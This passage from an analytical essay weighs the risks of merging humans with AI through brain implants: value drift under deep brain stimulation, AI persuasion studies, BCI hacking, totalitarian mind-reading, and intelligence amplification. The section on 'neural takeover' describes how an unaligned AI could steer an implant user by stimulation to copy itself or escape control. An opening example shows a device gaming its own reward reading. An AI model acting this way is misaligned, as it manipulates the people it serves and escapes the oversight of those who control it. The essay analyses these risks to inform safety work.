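The engineer could limit stimulation to two units. The best possible reading would then be 14, with eight units of real benefit, so a cap works well in this case. A penalty of more than two for each unit of stimulation would also work. But to set the penalty, the engineer has to know roughly how much stimulation inflates the reading, which in a real brain would vary between people and from day to day. A more capable device might also find ways to raise the reading that the cap didn't cover, such as steering the user towards easy pleasures. Asking the user wouldn't settle the matter, because stimulation affects the answer. It would be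 better to ask after a week without stimulation, if the user agreed to that.

Real patients have had experiences of this kind. *Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation on the Lived Experience of Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Patients* reports interviews with 18 people who had electrodes implanted to treat obsessive-compulsive disorder. After a change of settings, usually an increase in voltage, seven had hypomanic phases, periods of unusually high energy and spirits that lasted about two days. Most of the seven enjoyed the phases and wished they had lasted longer, though two found them a bit too much. An algorithm that adjusted the voltage to please these patients might have learned to keep raising it.

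Some researchers who work on closed-loop stimulators share the concern. In *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials*, 30 per cent of the researchers raised unwanted effects on personality and identity, including mania. One worried that stimulation could change someone's personality "either inadvertently or maliciously". Others said that a patient may not recognise that their mental state is causing problems, making it harder for a trial team to decide when to intervene.

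### What deep brain stimulation does to people's wants

Deep brain stimulation provides the best evidence of how electronics can change what people want, because researchers have studied its psychological effects for more than twenty years. In Parkinson's disease, surgeons usually place the electrodes in the subthalamic nucleus, which helps hold back actions. Some patients have impulse-control disorders, such as compulsive gambling, shopping, binge eating or hypersexuality. The electrodes' contribution is hard to isolate because the standard dopamine drugs themselves raise the odds of impulsive or compulsive behaviour by two to three and a half times, and patients usually take much less of them after surgery.

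On average, impulse control improves after deep brain stimulation. Scherrer, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Impulsivity and Compulsivity After Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson’s Disease*, combined 12 studies with 582 patients. Before surgery, 28 per cent had an impulse-control disorder, and six to twelve months afterwards only 6 per cent did. Of the 162 who had one before surgery, 86 per cent improved. But 38 patients developed a new disorder, which in most cases was temporary.

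Other figures are less favourable. *Effects of STN and GPi Deep Brain Stimulation on Impulse Control Disorders* reviewed the records of 159 patients and found that 17, about one in nine, developed an impulse-control disorder after surgery. *Medications, Deep Brain Stimulation, and Other Factors Influencing Impulse Control Disorders* cites a survey in which 67 per cent of Parkinson's centres reported new cases. That figure doesn't show how common the disorders are, since a centre with one case counts as much as a centre with fifty. Only 13 per cent of the centres used consistent, formal assessments, so many may have missed cases.

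The drugs may explain much of this. *Neuropsychological aspects of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease* (2026) describes a year-long study that found no lasting difference in severity between patients with stimulators and patients who had no surgery. Lower drug doses largely accounted for the early improvement after surgery. According to the review, new cases may come from misplaced electrodes or from doses that doctors didn't reduce enough.

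Researchers can separate the effects of stimulation from those of drugs by testing the same patient with the stimulator on and off. Scherrer and colleagues found no sign, across four studies with 108 patients, that stimulation makes people take a small reward instead of waiting for a larger one, but it may make them act too fast when they face competing choices. Electrode placement also matters. One team studied patients whose electrodes sat at different depths on the two sides of the brain, and traced the loss of restraint to the lower part of the nucleus. *Hyperdirect projections from the supplementary motor area mediate subthalamic stimulation effects* (2026) also found that stimulation weakens restraint, slightly on average but more in some patients.

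Someone with less restraint may still have the same values and regret every bet. A change in character or values would be more worrying for coupled systems, and there is less evidence about it.

De Haan, Rietveld and colleagues asked the 18 OCD patients whether they had changed as people (*Becoming more oneself?*, 2017). Thirteen felt more themselves, four felt unchanged and one felt less herself. These numbers aren't rates for patients in general, because the researchers chose people for their varied experiences. One man, called Adrian in the paper, lost about 95 per cent of his compulsions. He seemed completely different within minutes of the first stimulation, and his taste in music later moved from the Rolling Stones to Johnny Cash. Adrian believed he had become the man he would have been without OCD. His wife felt that he was "not the man I married". No one can settle which of them was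 right, because his OCD began at 13 and he had never been an adult without it.

Patients may also fail to notice a change. De Haan and colleagues cite a study of 40 Parkinson's patients whose relatives found them less thoughtful and more impulsive after surgery, while the patients reported no such difference. De Haan's team compares this to being drunk, since drunk people rarely see their condition as a problem.

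A better-designed study was more reassuring. In *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation*, Merner, Frazier and colleagues (2024) asked Parkinson's patients before surgery which three personal characteristics they most feared losing. Forty-nine patients and their care partners, mostly spouses, rated those characteristics before surgery and again six and twelve months after it. At six months, 23 patients reported a clear increase in at least one characteristic and four reported a clear decrease, and the care partners gave similar ratings. The study had no comparison group without surgery, but patients named what they valued before the device could influence their answer.

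Studies that rely on patients' memories report more negative changes. In *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy* (2025), 12 of 17 patients with stimulators said they had become less outgoing, and 11 said they had become less conscientious. But 10 of 15 patients treated with a drug pump also reported becoming less conscientious, so the advancing disease or faulty memories may explain part of the change. Experiences vary in other conditions too. Patients whose depression lifted felt reconnected with who they had been before it, according to *Personal and relational changes following deep brain stimulation for treatment-resistant depression*, a study of six patients and five caregivers. *Losing Meaning* mentions others who reported "feeling like a robot".

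The dispute over whether deep brain stimulation itself changes personality is unlikely to end soon. *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality* (Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues, 2018) discusses a review by Gilbert and colleagues, which found that only 12.5 per cent of first-hand studies gave significant evidence of a link between stimulation and changes in personality or sense of self. None of the eight primary studies of the question had a control group. A patient might change because of the current, or because of feeling well after decades of illness. Switching the device off often can't show which, because the benefit and the change disappear together. A proper test would need a group who had recovered equally well without stimulation, but doctors mostly offer stimulation to people for whom other treatments have failed.

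Pugh and colleagues think the cause of the changes matters less than whether they are morally important. That may be right in a clinic, but the cause matters a lot for augmentation. Changes caused by the current would still affect a healthy scientist, but those caused by recovery would not, because she has no illness to recover from.

This evidence shows that a few electrodes and a pulse generator, with no intelligence, can alter restraint, mood and perhaps taste, sometimes without the patient noticing. It is much weaker evidence about deeper aims, because the studies covered gambling, moods and personality traits, not whether patients grew keener on power or cared less about strangers. The electrodes also sat in circuits involved in movement, reward and mood, and an implant in areas used for mathematics might not change what a person wants. None of the patients had a device that did their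 reasoning for them, so the evidence can't show whether the patient's goals or the device's would prevail if one did.

### When greater ability changes the goals

Even electronics that worked exactly as their owner intended might change the owner's goals, because a large gain in understanding can do that by itself. niplav mentions ontological crises, in which someone's picture of the world changes so much that the things they cared about no longer seem to exist. For example, a devout person who loses their faith has to work out what remains of the duties they thought they owed to God. Most people get through such a crisis over several years, with help from others who have had one. Someone who understood the world far better than anybody else might have several in quick succession, and nobody could advise them. niplav also fears that augmented humans could become "drunk with power".

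This is why the word "modestly" matters so much in Yudkowsky and Soares's case. Benson-Tilsen set a target of seven standard deviations partly for the same reason, since changing the process that makes humans carries many risks and going further would add unnecessary ones. The merge proposals have no such stopping point. A coupled system might stay modest enough for the argument from human architecture to apply, or it might keep pace with AI, but it is hard to see how it could do both.

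A coupled system starts with an advantage over a whole brain emulation because it keeps the original structures beneath the cortex alive, so nobody has to model them. Benson-Tilsen worries that an emulation's values would drift, partly because of these structures, which are especially important to what people value. Their physiology varies more than the cortex's, so modeling them accurately would take much more research. Engineers would probably fill the gaps with whatever seemed to work, whereas in a human brain a normal childhood shapes those details.

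The advantage shrinks as the electronic share grows, because engineers would also have to learn by trial and error what works in simulated cortex. An emulation has some safety advantages of its own, because its operators could inspect every part of it and run the same thought twice with one thing changed. If its values went wrong, they could also restore a saved copy, which a living brain doesn't have.

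### Whether the original person would survive

The philosopher Susan Schneider raises a more basic objection, that merging with AI might end the person who attempts it. In an interview with John Horgan, *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?*, she imagines a shop in 2040 that sells brain enhancements. One package, Merge, moves all of the customer's mental functions to the cloud over five years. If the self depends on a working brain, a customer who replaces too much of it with microchips will at some point die, however well the chips perform. Schneider calls this "brain drain".

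Schneider also worries about consciousness, because nobody knows whether microchips can support it. If they can't, each replacement of brain tissue with a chip might remove some of the person's experience, and the resulting system might behave like the person without feeling anything. She thinks researchers can eventually find out, and has proposed two tests for consciousness in machines. Until then, she would choose slow biological enhancements for herself.

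Schneider described merging with AI as potentially "suicide for the human mind" in the *Financial Times*, Futurism's *Scientist* reports. She is less alarmed by small changes. TNW (2019) quotes her as saying that a few chips "wouldn't have a dire impact", and that any line between survival and death, whether at 15 per cent replacement or 75, seems arbitrary. In *The Future of the Mind*, she describes someone who adds one chip for memory, another for the internet, and then more and more, and she asks, "At what point will you even be you?"

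Her argument is strongest against replacing the brain. An implant that adds to a working brain leaves in place what she thinks the self may depend on, so it should cause no brain drain unless it damages or displaces much of that brain. McConaghy's dying 90-year-old, who discards the biological brain, faces the risk she warns about.

Whether the original person survives is also a separate question from whether the result is safe for others. A successor with the same goals could be harmless even if the original had died, and a person who survived could still become a tyrant. The argument about survival matters for existential risk mainly because the new hardware might not be conscious. If most of humanity moved into hardware that felt nothing, and nobody realised, most of what was valuable about the future might be lost while everything appeared to be going well. This is very unlikely in the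 next fifteen years, but it would be a reason to keep biological brains until someone had established whether the hardware was conscious.

### Gradual change, off switches and consent

Defenders of coupling can reply that it could be gradual. De Haan and colleagues note that stimulation often works faster than other therapies, which leaves patients and families less time to adapt, and they cite the view that gradual changes are less likely to disrupt a person's identity. Slow changes also give other people a chance to step in. But slow drift is harder to notice, because the person who approves each upgrade may already have been changed by the last one. If each upgrade preserved 98 per cent of what someone cared about, and the losses compounded, only about 67 per cent would remain after 20 upgrades, although no single step would have seemed alarming. Values can't be measured in percentages,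 but the example shows why each upgrade should be compared with the person's original values as well as with the last version. Using the method of Merner and colleagues, volunteers could write down before the first operation what they most feared losing, and people who knew them could check for it after every upgrade.

Reversibility offers more protection, at least for devices like today's. Doctors can turn a stimulator off, but they can't reverse most other brain surgery. However, Pugh and colleagues point out that a patient may want one thing with the stimulator on and another with it off, and doctors then have to decide which wish to follow. Most drugs wear off, so patients regularly find out what they are like with less of the drug in their system. A stimulator often runs continuously, so patients are usually under its influence when they decide whether to stop it. *Ethical, legal, and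 sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation* describes patients who nevertheless chose removal for reasons of agency or identity, though it also reports that some people with implants felt liberated by what the technology let them do.

Switching off the electronics would be much harder for someone who relied on them for most of their thinking. They might lose their job, their closest relationships and their grasp of their own plans. Their brain would also keep whatever it had learned while the electronics were on, and the effects of their actions on other people would remain.

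Consent has a similar weakness. *Consent in flux* argues that a device may undermine users' ability to give informed consent once they experience it as part of their bodies. People can't know before getting an implant how they will judge it afterwards, and if they later approve of it, the implant itself may have caused that approval. Even perfect consent protects only the user, because nobody else has agreed to live alongside a far more powerful mind whose goals might shift.

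Perhaps the best reply is that ordinary people's values drift too. Parenthood, war, religious conversion and sudden wealth all change what people care about, and few people would avoid having children for that reason. De Haan and colleagues cite the bioethicist Françoise Baylis, who argues that identity is always changing and that deep brain stimulation threatens it only when people can no longer help author their own lives. On this view it would be unfair to demand that a coupled system never change its goals. If a person's goals change through learning they would have endorsed beforehand, that isn't value drift, and most of the OCD patients welcomed how they had changed.

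But ordinary drift in people's goals is tolerable partly because people have limited power and drift in different directions. Urban reports that Musk relies on something similar when he imagines billions of human-AI pairs keeping one another in check. That would work if the pairs went wrong independently, but if they all ran the same company's software, one faulty update could shift the goals of millions of people in the same direction overnight, leaving few of them unchanged enough to object.

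## Who else could gain control of a coupled brain

A faulty update could shift millions of people's goals by accident, but someone could also send an update designed to do so. The sender might be an AI, a criminal, a hostile state, or the user's own government or employer.

### An AI at the other end of the link

The most direct danger is what niplav calls "neural takeover", in which an AI that can stimulate its user's brain gains control of that person. People who worry about AI have often assumed that a dangerous system would start out without robots or factories and would need human help to act in the world. An AI connected to a brain might get that help by using the person to start more copies of itself, preferably on more powerful computers or near manufacturing equipment. Limiting the link to a few bits and one small region might not be enough, because activity in one part of the brain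 can affect other parts. Humans have some resistance to manipulation through speech because they evolved among others who tried it, but they evolved no comparable resistance to electrical stimulation of their neurons.

To control someone through a brain implant, an AI would need write access to circuits that affect choices, a way to observe the results, and freedom to choose the stimulation. Present stimulators are too crude to plant a plan in someone's head, but deep brain stimulation can already change mood and restraint. An AI could steer users by making them feel content when they followed its suggestions and uneasy when they didn't, leaving them to work out the details.

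Hijacking one person might be enough to endanger everyone if that person ran a large data centre or controlled an AI company's security. The harm would then spread through ordinary computers, without anyone else being hijacked. This argument is somewhat weaker than it was in 2021, because companies now let AI agents browse the internet and run code, which gives an unaligned AI easier ways to escape than through a surgical implant.

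A device that only reads the brain closes off this route because it can't stimulate the brain. niplav still worries that the AI would learn about human psychology faster. This may matter because an AI that watched its user's brain respond to each sentence could drop the arguments that caused irritation and press the ones that worked. It would read the brain through the device and slowly influence it through the screen, forming a closed loop. How much the brain signals would add depends on how persuasive an AI already is without them.

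### Persuasion without an implant

AI is already very persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments by a team that included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. The team compared the change in their ratings with the change among people who had chatted about something non-political.

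The AI shifted opinions by about 13 points, compared with 4.7 for randomly chosen members of the public, 6.9 for professional canvassers and 8.3 for elite debaters. The debaters, who included four world champions, had picked the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing. After coaching with the AI that had beaten them, they shifted opinions by 9.7 points, though the improvement could be due to chance.

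The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it supplies. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human message lengths and typing speeds, it made only about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Participants mostly could not tell which claims were false, and false claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as true ones.

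In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while talking to canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity raised it by 7 pence.

These effects faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and after about four and a half months Hackenburg and colleagues detected no effect on a new donation. The participants had also volunteered for paid conversations, which lasted a median of 10 to 14 minutes. Outside a study, an AI would first have to get people to listen for that long.

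Write access could change how an argument feels and renew that feeling every day instead of letting it fade. It wouldn't add more facts, because nobody knows how to write an argument into the cortex. It might also work on people whom conversation would never persuade. Among participants who opposed a policy at first, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, so more than half still did not.

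An AI that needed some human helpers could find them by text, since hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week and only a few dozen have Neuralink implants. It wouldn't have to be one of the largest models either. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) describes earlier research with nearly 77,000 people, in which small, widely available models could be tuned to persuade as well as huge ones. Write access to the brain would matter most if the AI needed help from one particular person, such as the engineer who could shut it down.

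### Criminals and hostile states

A criminal or a foreign intelligence service would have to break into the device. In *Cyber Risks to Next-Gen Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Schroder, Sirbu and colleagues (2025) think remote attacks are the main risk, because few people can physically reach a device inside someone's head. Newer implants exchange data with phones, clinicians' computers and sometimes the internet, and a weakness in any of these may expose the implant. In *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods*, Bagley, Rose and colleagues (2026) add that someone could tamper with a device before it reaches the patient.

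An attacker who broke into a read-only device could steal recordings or falsify the output. Researchers have made EEG headsets register brain activity that never happened, and a similar attack on a speech implant could make it say things its user didn't intend. Stolen recordings may also reveal more as decoders improve, so a thief could keep them for later. Bagley and colleagues cite a study that identified more than fifty kinds of mental process in brain scans archived for unrelated purposes.

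An attacker with write access to an implant could cause unwanted movements, sensations or moods. They could also switch off a treatment and demand money to restore it. If they disabled the implant, the victim might need surgery to replace it.

Most of the evidence for these dangers comes from laboratory work and attacks on other medical devices. In 2011, for example, researchers took remote control of an insulin pump. Schroder and colleagues cite a survey of seven devices, including Medtronic's and Neuralink's, that found none supported encryption. The survey dates from 2020 and includes laboratory prototypes, so it may not describe current products. Encryption uses some of a device's limited power, but the same research group designed a chip that could encrypt data within a safe power limit.

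People disagree about whether security is catching up. *When Thoughts Go Digital* (2026), an article from the law firm Cooley, praises industry leaders for "moving just as fast as the technology itself". Bagley and colleagues think security research lags far behind, and report that defences designed specifically for BCIs exist only as research prototypes. Some of them work at a neurosecurity institute, which gives them a reason to stress the danger, but their account is more convincing because they name each missing defence.

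Schroder and colleagues fear that a flaw in a standard device could affect millions of users at once and incapacitate the people who run critical infrastructure. The number of suppliers makes a large difference here. Suppose, for illustration, that attackers have a 1 per cent chance each year of taking over all of a given company's implants. If one company supplies everyone, that is also the chance of losing every user together. If ten independent companies each supply a tenth of users, the chance that at least one is lost rises to

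$$1 - 0.99^{10} \approx 9.6\%$$

but the chance of losing all ten in the same year is 0.01¹⁰, which is effectively zero. The expected number of victims is the same in both cases. For existential risk, ten small disasters are much better than one total disaster, because the people who escape can help the others recover. Real companies share chips, software and cloud servers, so having several suppliers would protect users less than this.

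An attack on a few people whose jobs let them cause great harm could be worse than an attack on millions, which would probably not end humanity's prospects while billions had no implant. Schroder and colleagues mostly consider average patients, who are likely to face unskilled opportunists, and they expect prominent people to attract more targeted attacks. Augmentation would put implants into such people, because the first healthy users would probably include leading scientists and perhaps officials. Read access to an AI researcher's brain might help a hostile state steal a dangerous model. Write access to a national leader's brain could be disastrous in a nuclear crisis, even if it only made the leader slightly more reckless.

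### What a safety guarantee can cover

Engineers would like to prove that a device is safe whatever happens to it. Downing, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Fuzzing the brain*, tested neural networks that convert camera images into stimulation for artificial vision. The pulses have to stay within limits that protect the tissue. For each electrode, the charge depends on the pulse's duration *p* and its amplitude *a*, so

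$$p \times a \le \text{charge limit}$$

Other limits cover the total current and the number of electrodes active at once. The team rotated, blurred, brightened or otherwise altered ordinary images, and kept the versions that made the network behave in new ways. Many of these versions pushed the output over a limit. The tests involved no patients, and real implants have safeguards that reduce or block excessive pulses. But those safeguards protect only tissue, so a pattern of pulses could stay within every limit and still make someone trust the wrong person.

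Guarantees for software that reads the brain have a different weakness. Bindra (2026), in *When Certificates Fail*, examined a common type of mathematical certificate, which limits how far a decoder's output can move when its input changes slightly:

$$\lVert f(x+\delta) - f(x) \rVert \le L\,\epsilon$$

Here *f* is the decoder, *x* is the brain signal, *δ* is a disturbance no larger than *ε*, and *L* is an upper limit on the decoder's sensitivity. Bindra applied this certificate, which limits how far a decoder's scores can move, to EEG decoders that guess which movement a person is imagining. At one level of deliberate disturbance, a decoder's accuracy fell by 25.7 per cent, yet the certificate remained valid for all nine people tested. *L* was set so high that the certificate gave almost no useful information. For example, if the right answer leads the next one by two points, knowing that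 no score will move by more than fifty doesn't show whether the decoder will still choose the right answer.

Bindra also found that data inside a decoder could reveal who the user was. Another program picked out the right person 48.1 per cent of the time, compared with 6.7 per cent by chance, although nobody had trained the decoder to recognise people.

Bagley and colleagues recommend formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. Such a proof could show that an implant never exceeds a current limit or accepts an update without the manufacturer's digital signature. Proving that stimulation leaves the user's judgement alone would require defining judgement in terms of voltages and neurons, which nobody can do. A signature also gives no protection if the manufacturer itself sends a harmful update, perhaps on a government's orders.

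### The user's own government or employer

A government can order a company to hand over a device's recordings or change its software, or it can make the device compulsory. It doesn't have to find a flaw in the device to do any of this. An employer has less power, but it can make wearing a headset a condition of the job.

An employer would need only a wearable, read-only headset to monitor its staff's attention, tiredness or stress. The harm would usually be limited to those staff, but it could extend to everyone else if the company were building dangerous AI and used the headsets to find researchers who had doubts or were planning to warn outsiders. Workplace headsets could also get millions of people used to being monitored, and leave the equipment in place for a later government to use.

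In *A new x-risk factor*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Rafferty (2020) argues that BCIs could make totalitarian rule permanent. Dictators fall partly because they can't tell who is only pretending to be loyal. A device that read attitudes could expose officials who hid their doubts, perhaps before they had told anyone. With write access, the state could also create affection for the leader, suppress anger, or cause pain whenever a forbidden thought appeared. It could put implants in captured dissidents and make them lead the police to their friends. Nobody would be left to organise a revolt or a coup, and nuclear weapons would deter foreign armies.

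Rafferty adds that free countries could still become dictatorships, while dictatorships could no longer become free. A simple model shows why that matters. If each free country has a chance *q* of becoming a dictatorship in any century, and each dictatorship has a chance *r* of becoming free, the share of free countries eventually settles at

$$\frac{r}{q+r}$$

If *q* and *r* are both 20 per cent, half of all countries will be free in the long run. If BCIs reduce *r* to zero, no country will be free in the long run, however small *q* is and even if no country conquers the world. But the change would be slow. With *q* at 20 per cent, about 80 per cent of today's free countries would still be free after one century, and about 11 per cent after ten.

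Rafferty estimates the risk over the next hundred years by multiplying five probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Cautious estimate | Higher estimate | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiently advanced BCIs become popular | 70% | 85% | Researchers expect them, and they seem easier to build than AGI |
| A government uses them to control much of its population | 30% | 70% | Many authoritarian governments would have a strong motive |
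| This kind of rule spreads worldwide | 5% | 10% | Conquest is unlikely, but countries could succumb one by one |
| It reaches practically everyone | 90% | 95% | Dominant regimes could absorb the remaining free populations |
| It lasts as long as humanity does | 90% | 95% | No internal opposition would remain |
| All five | 0.85% | 5.4% | |

The economist Bryan Caplan put the chance of a lasting world tyranny at 5 per cent over a thousand years, or about 0.5 per cent per century if the risk is spread evenly. Even Rafferty's cautious figure is higher than that, though he says he is confident in his estimates only to within a factor of a hundred, and moderately confident to within a factor of ten.

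The first probability has the most evidence, though that evidence is weak. In a 2011 survey, 86 per cent of BCI researchers expected devices for healthy users to be on the market within ten years. Simple EEG headsets did go on sale, but they can't read a person's political opinions. The other probabilities are Rafferty's own judgements.

### Objections to the estimate

A commenter who had looked into the question at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute thought 70 per cent was too high, because experiments on living brains are slow and AGI would probably arrive before reliable mind-reading and control. Shulman (2023), in *Comment on ‘We have to upgrade’*, likewise expects little from brain enhancement before AGI. If they are right, the future of dictatorship will depend much more on who controls AI than on who controls implants.

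The same commenter thought another of Rafferty's numbers was too low. A totalitarian state could outgrow the others, for instance by leading in AI or in settling space, without having to conquer them or wait for them to change. Free countries might also use the technology to stay free, by having a device check that soldiers meant it when they swore to defend the constitution.

Reading thoughts may also be harder than Rafferty assumed. Because each brain represents complex ideas in its own way, a decoder trained on one person may not work on another. Even with cooperative users, Kunz and colleagues could not decode free thought. Another reader suggested that citizens might learn to think forbidden thoughts in forms the device didn't recognise.

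A decoder that was usually right would still make many mistakes. In a country of a million people, 1,000 of them secret opponents of the regime, a headset that classified 95 per cent of both groups correctly would flag 950 opponents, but also 49,950 loyal citizens. About 98 per cent of the people it flagged would be innocent. No fair court could convict anyone on that evidence. A dictatorship might not care, and if people believed the headset worked, fear alone could stop them from organising.

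Other readers doubted that the regime would last. A dictator would eventually die or change course, and the officials running the system would either be free enough to plot or be controlled by someone who was. One reader observed that successful revolts nearly always involve defections from the elite, and that Romania's 1989 revolution was closer to a coup by the security services than a popular uprising. Giving everyone implants might prevent such defections, but that would have to include the regime's own leaders, who have the most power to refuse.

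Reliable mind-reading could also reduce existential risk. Two readers pointed out that world leaders could prove they were keeping their promises, perhaps by declaring twice a day, under a lie detector, that they had no secret weapons programme or AI project. If this worked, agreements to slow down AI would be much easier to enforce. But it would require the same technology that a dictator wants, and each country would have to trust that the other's detector was genuine.

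These objections make permanent world tyranny through BCIs very unlikely in the next fifteen years. They are weaker against the second step in Rafferty's table, because a government could start with cheap headsets that read only attention and stress. Building coupled systems for healthy people affects this risk mainly by making brain devices common sooner, since medicine will keep improving the underlying technology anyway.

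### What existing safeguards reach

Regulators and lawmakers have mostly written rules for companies, so existing protection is strongest against careless manufacturers and data sellers.

| Safeguard | What it does | Which outsiders it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| US and EU device regulation | Sets safety requirements for medical implants; a 2022 US law also requires cybersecurity information from manufacturers | Criminals and hostile states, by making break-ins harder |
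| Neural-data laws in Colorado, California, Montana and Connecticut | Give people some control over brain data that companies hold | Some employers; also criminals, if companies store less data |
| Chile's constitutional amendment of 2021 | Protects brain activity and the information taken from it | Chile's own government, and companies there |
| UNESCO's Recommendation of November 2025 | Advises governments to protect mental privacy and freedom of thought | Governments and employers, but only as advice |

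Schroder and colleagues note that the EU puts medical BCIs that stimulate the brain in its highest risk class and those that only monitor it in a lower one. That makes sense for patient safety, but read-only devices may be the greater surveillance danger because they are much easier to put on millions of people. Implants also stay in the body for 12 to 15 years, so some will still be in use after the security they were approved with is outdated.

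In 2023 Chile's Supreme Court applied the amendment when it ordered the American company Emotiv to delete brain data that one of its headsets had collected from a former senator, Guido Girardi. A constitutional right can also restrain the state, as long as the courts remain independent. The American laws are narrower. Colorado's covers neural data only if a company uses it, or intends to use it, to identify someone, and it exempts data about people acting as employees. California's covers employees, but neither law stops a government agency from collecting brain data.

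UNESCO's member states went further in a Recommendation that warns against using neurotechnology to monitor employees' productivity and calls for explicit consent. It isn't binding, so a government that wanted to read its citizens' minds could ignore it. The EU's AI Act is binding, and it bans employers from using AI systems to infer workers' emotions from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons.

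None of these laws was designed to stop an unaligned AI. Security rules might keep one from breaking into an implant, but they wouldn't help if the user chose to connect to the AI. Hardware limits could do more. A device without a stimulator couldn't be used for neural takeover, whatever software it ran, and fixed limits on stimulation would at least narrow what an AI could do with write access. Schroder and colleagues also want users to be able to switch off the wireless link, and to let someone view their data without letting that person change the device's settings.

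Hardware limits would also protect people from their own government for longer than laws would, since a dictator can repeal a law more easily than refit millions of devices. If the devices were refitted, people with headsets could still take them off and risk punishment, but people with implants would need a surgeon to remove them.

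## Whether smarter humans would make AI safer or more dangerous

Even if the electronics works, nobody hijacks it, and its users keep their goals, they would still affect existential risk from AI, because some would build AI, some would try to make it safe, and some would regulate it. Merging humans with electronics would lower the risk from AI only if greater intelligence helped the people working on safety and regulation more than the people building AI.

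### The case that the risk falls

Benson-Tilsen, writing as tsvibt, relies partly on the judgement of Yudkowsky and others who favour amplification, but also offers independent arguments. One is the reversal test, which Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed in 2006 to expose bias towards the status quo. Under this test, someone who thinks that raising and lowering some quantity would both be bad must believe the present level is about the best possible, and should explain why. Benson-Tilsen thinks that making people less intelligent would not reduce existential risk and that today's level is unlikely to be the safest, so more intelligence would probably reduce the risk.

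Benson-Tilsen admits this isn't a proof, and someone who worries mainly about AI can reject its first step, because if every AI researcher were a little less intelligent, dangerous AI would arrive later and people would have longer to prepare. The test also compares steady levels of intelligence, whereas the near-term danger may come from the change between them. Laws, schools and professional norms fit the range of intelligence people have now, and a sudden shift could weaken them before anything replaced them.

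Another argument is that good outcomes require more ideas than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but healing the patient requires knowing where to cut, how deep, and what to do next. Similarly, it is easier to build an AI that causes havoc than one that benefits people. People can't learn to build the beneficial kind by trial and error if the first failure is fatal. More brainpower should therefore help those trying to do good more than those who only want something powerful.

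Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that the best human researchers aren't yet good enough. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, they compare alignment researchers to alchemists, who were repeatedly convinced they had learned to make gold. Humans are bad at telling whether they know how to do something or only believe they do. Somewhat smarter people might notice when they were rationalising, and eventually expect success only when they were going to succeed. That would be very useful in a field where a confident mistake could leave no chance to try again. But they say such people would need years or decades, and couldn't win a race against AI companies.

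Benson-Tilsen also expects greater human intelligence to reduce the motive for building AI. People want AI to cure diseases, slow ageing and make goods cheaper. If millions of human geniuses were already doing this, people would have less reason to gamble on AI and would find the gamble harder to justify in public. Smarter AI researchers might also see the danger. Even those who didn't would find it harder to dismiss warnings from large numbers of people who were obviously cleverer and better informed.

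Current evidence for that last hope is discouraging. A reader of Benson-Tilsen's second essay, guessing their own IQ at 145, estimated that about 11 million people are smarter and that almost none of them work on existential risk from AI. Other readers thought 11 million was too high, but the point would hold even with one million. Ten years ago, one could have said that these people had never heard of the problem, but that explanation is much less plausible now. John von Neumann, one of the two scientists whom Yudkowsky and Soares use as a benchmark, helped design the atomic bomb and favoured a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union.

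Another reader, in a comment headed *If AI is naturally far more difficult than intelligence enhancement*, asked for evidence that researchers at von Neumann's level would be much better than ordinary clever ones at making AI safe. The commenter's suggested standard was that a general AI built by such researchers should be at least twice as likely to be safe. Nobody has such evidence, because nobody has yet built a general AI to test this on.

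### Why the risk might rise instead

Benson-Tilsen's sequel, *HIA and X-risk part 2*, lists every reason the first essay might be wrong. Benson-Tilsen doesn't believe all of them and still thinks amplification is worth pursuing, but says some are serious reasons to hesitate.

Most arguments on this question concern whether greater intelligence would speed up some kinds of work more than others. *Differential intellectual progress*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, explains that safe AI requires both the ability to build AI and a theory of how to make it safe, while unsafe AI requires only the first. Speeding up all research can therefore raise the risk.

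A simple model shows how. Suppose that, at today's pace, alignment needs *A* years of work and dangerously powerful AI needs *C* years. Augmentation makes alignment research *a* times as fast and AI research *c* times as fast. Alignment is ready first only if

$$\frac{A}{a} < \frac{C}{c}, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad \frac{a}{c} > \frac{A}{C}$$

Speeding up both by the same factor doesn't change which finishes first, but it leaves less time for everything else. The numbers below are invented and based on the assumption that passing and enforcing a law against dangerous AI takes ten years, however clever the researchers are.

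| | Alignment ready | Dangerous AI ready | Law in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 30 years | 15 years | 10 years |
| Both kinds of research twice as fast | 15 years | 7.5 years | 10 years |
| Alignment five times as fast, AI research twice as fast | 6 years | 7.5 years | 10 years |

Without augmentation, the law arrives in time. In the second row it arrives too late, even though alignment research speeds up as much as AI research. Augmentation solves the problem by itself only in the third row.

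The assumption about the law simplifies an argument by Benson-Tilsen. Persuading politicians that AI is dangerous takes explanation, negotiation and time for people to come to terms with the idea. It doesn't depend much on brilliant new insights, and most politicians and voters wouldn't be augmented. There may also be a threshold beyond which researchers can evade the rules, as tax evaders and film pirates do.

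Smarter humans might help AI research more than alignment research. Many AI engineers can work at once, each trying an idea, seeing whether the system improves, and combining the idea with others. Alignment researchers often have nothing to test, because the worst problems would appear only in systems far more capable than any they can safely study. They often make progress by learning why a whole class of solutions fails, and each newcomer has to absorb those lessons before contributing. Alignment research may also depend more on patience, humility and judgement, which an implant that improved calculation wouldn't provide.

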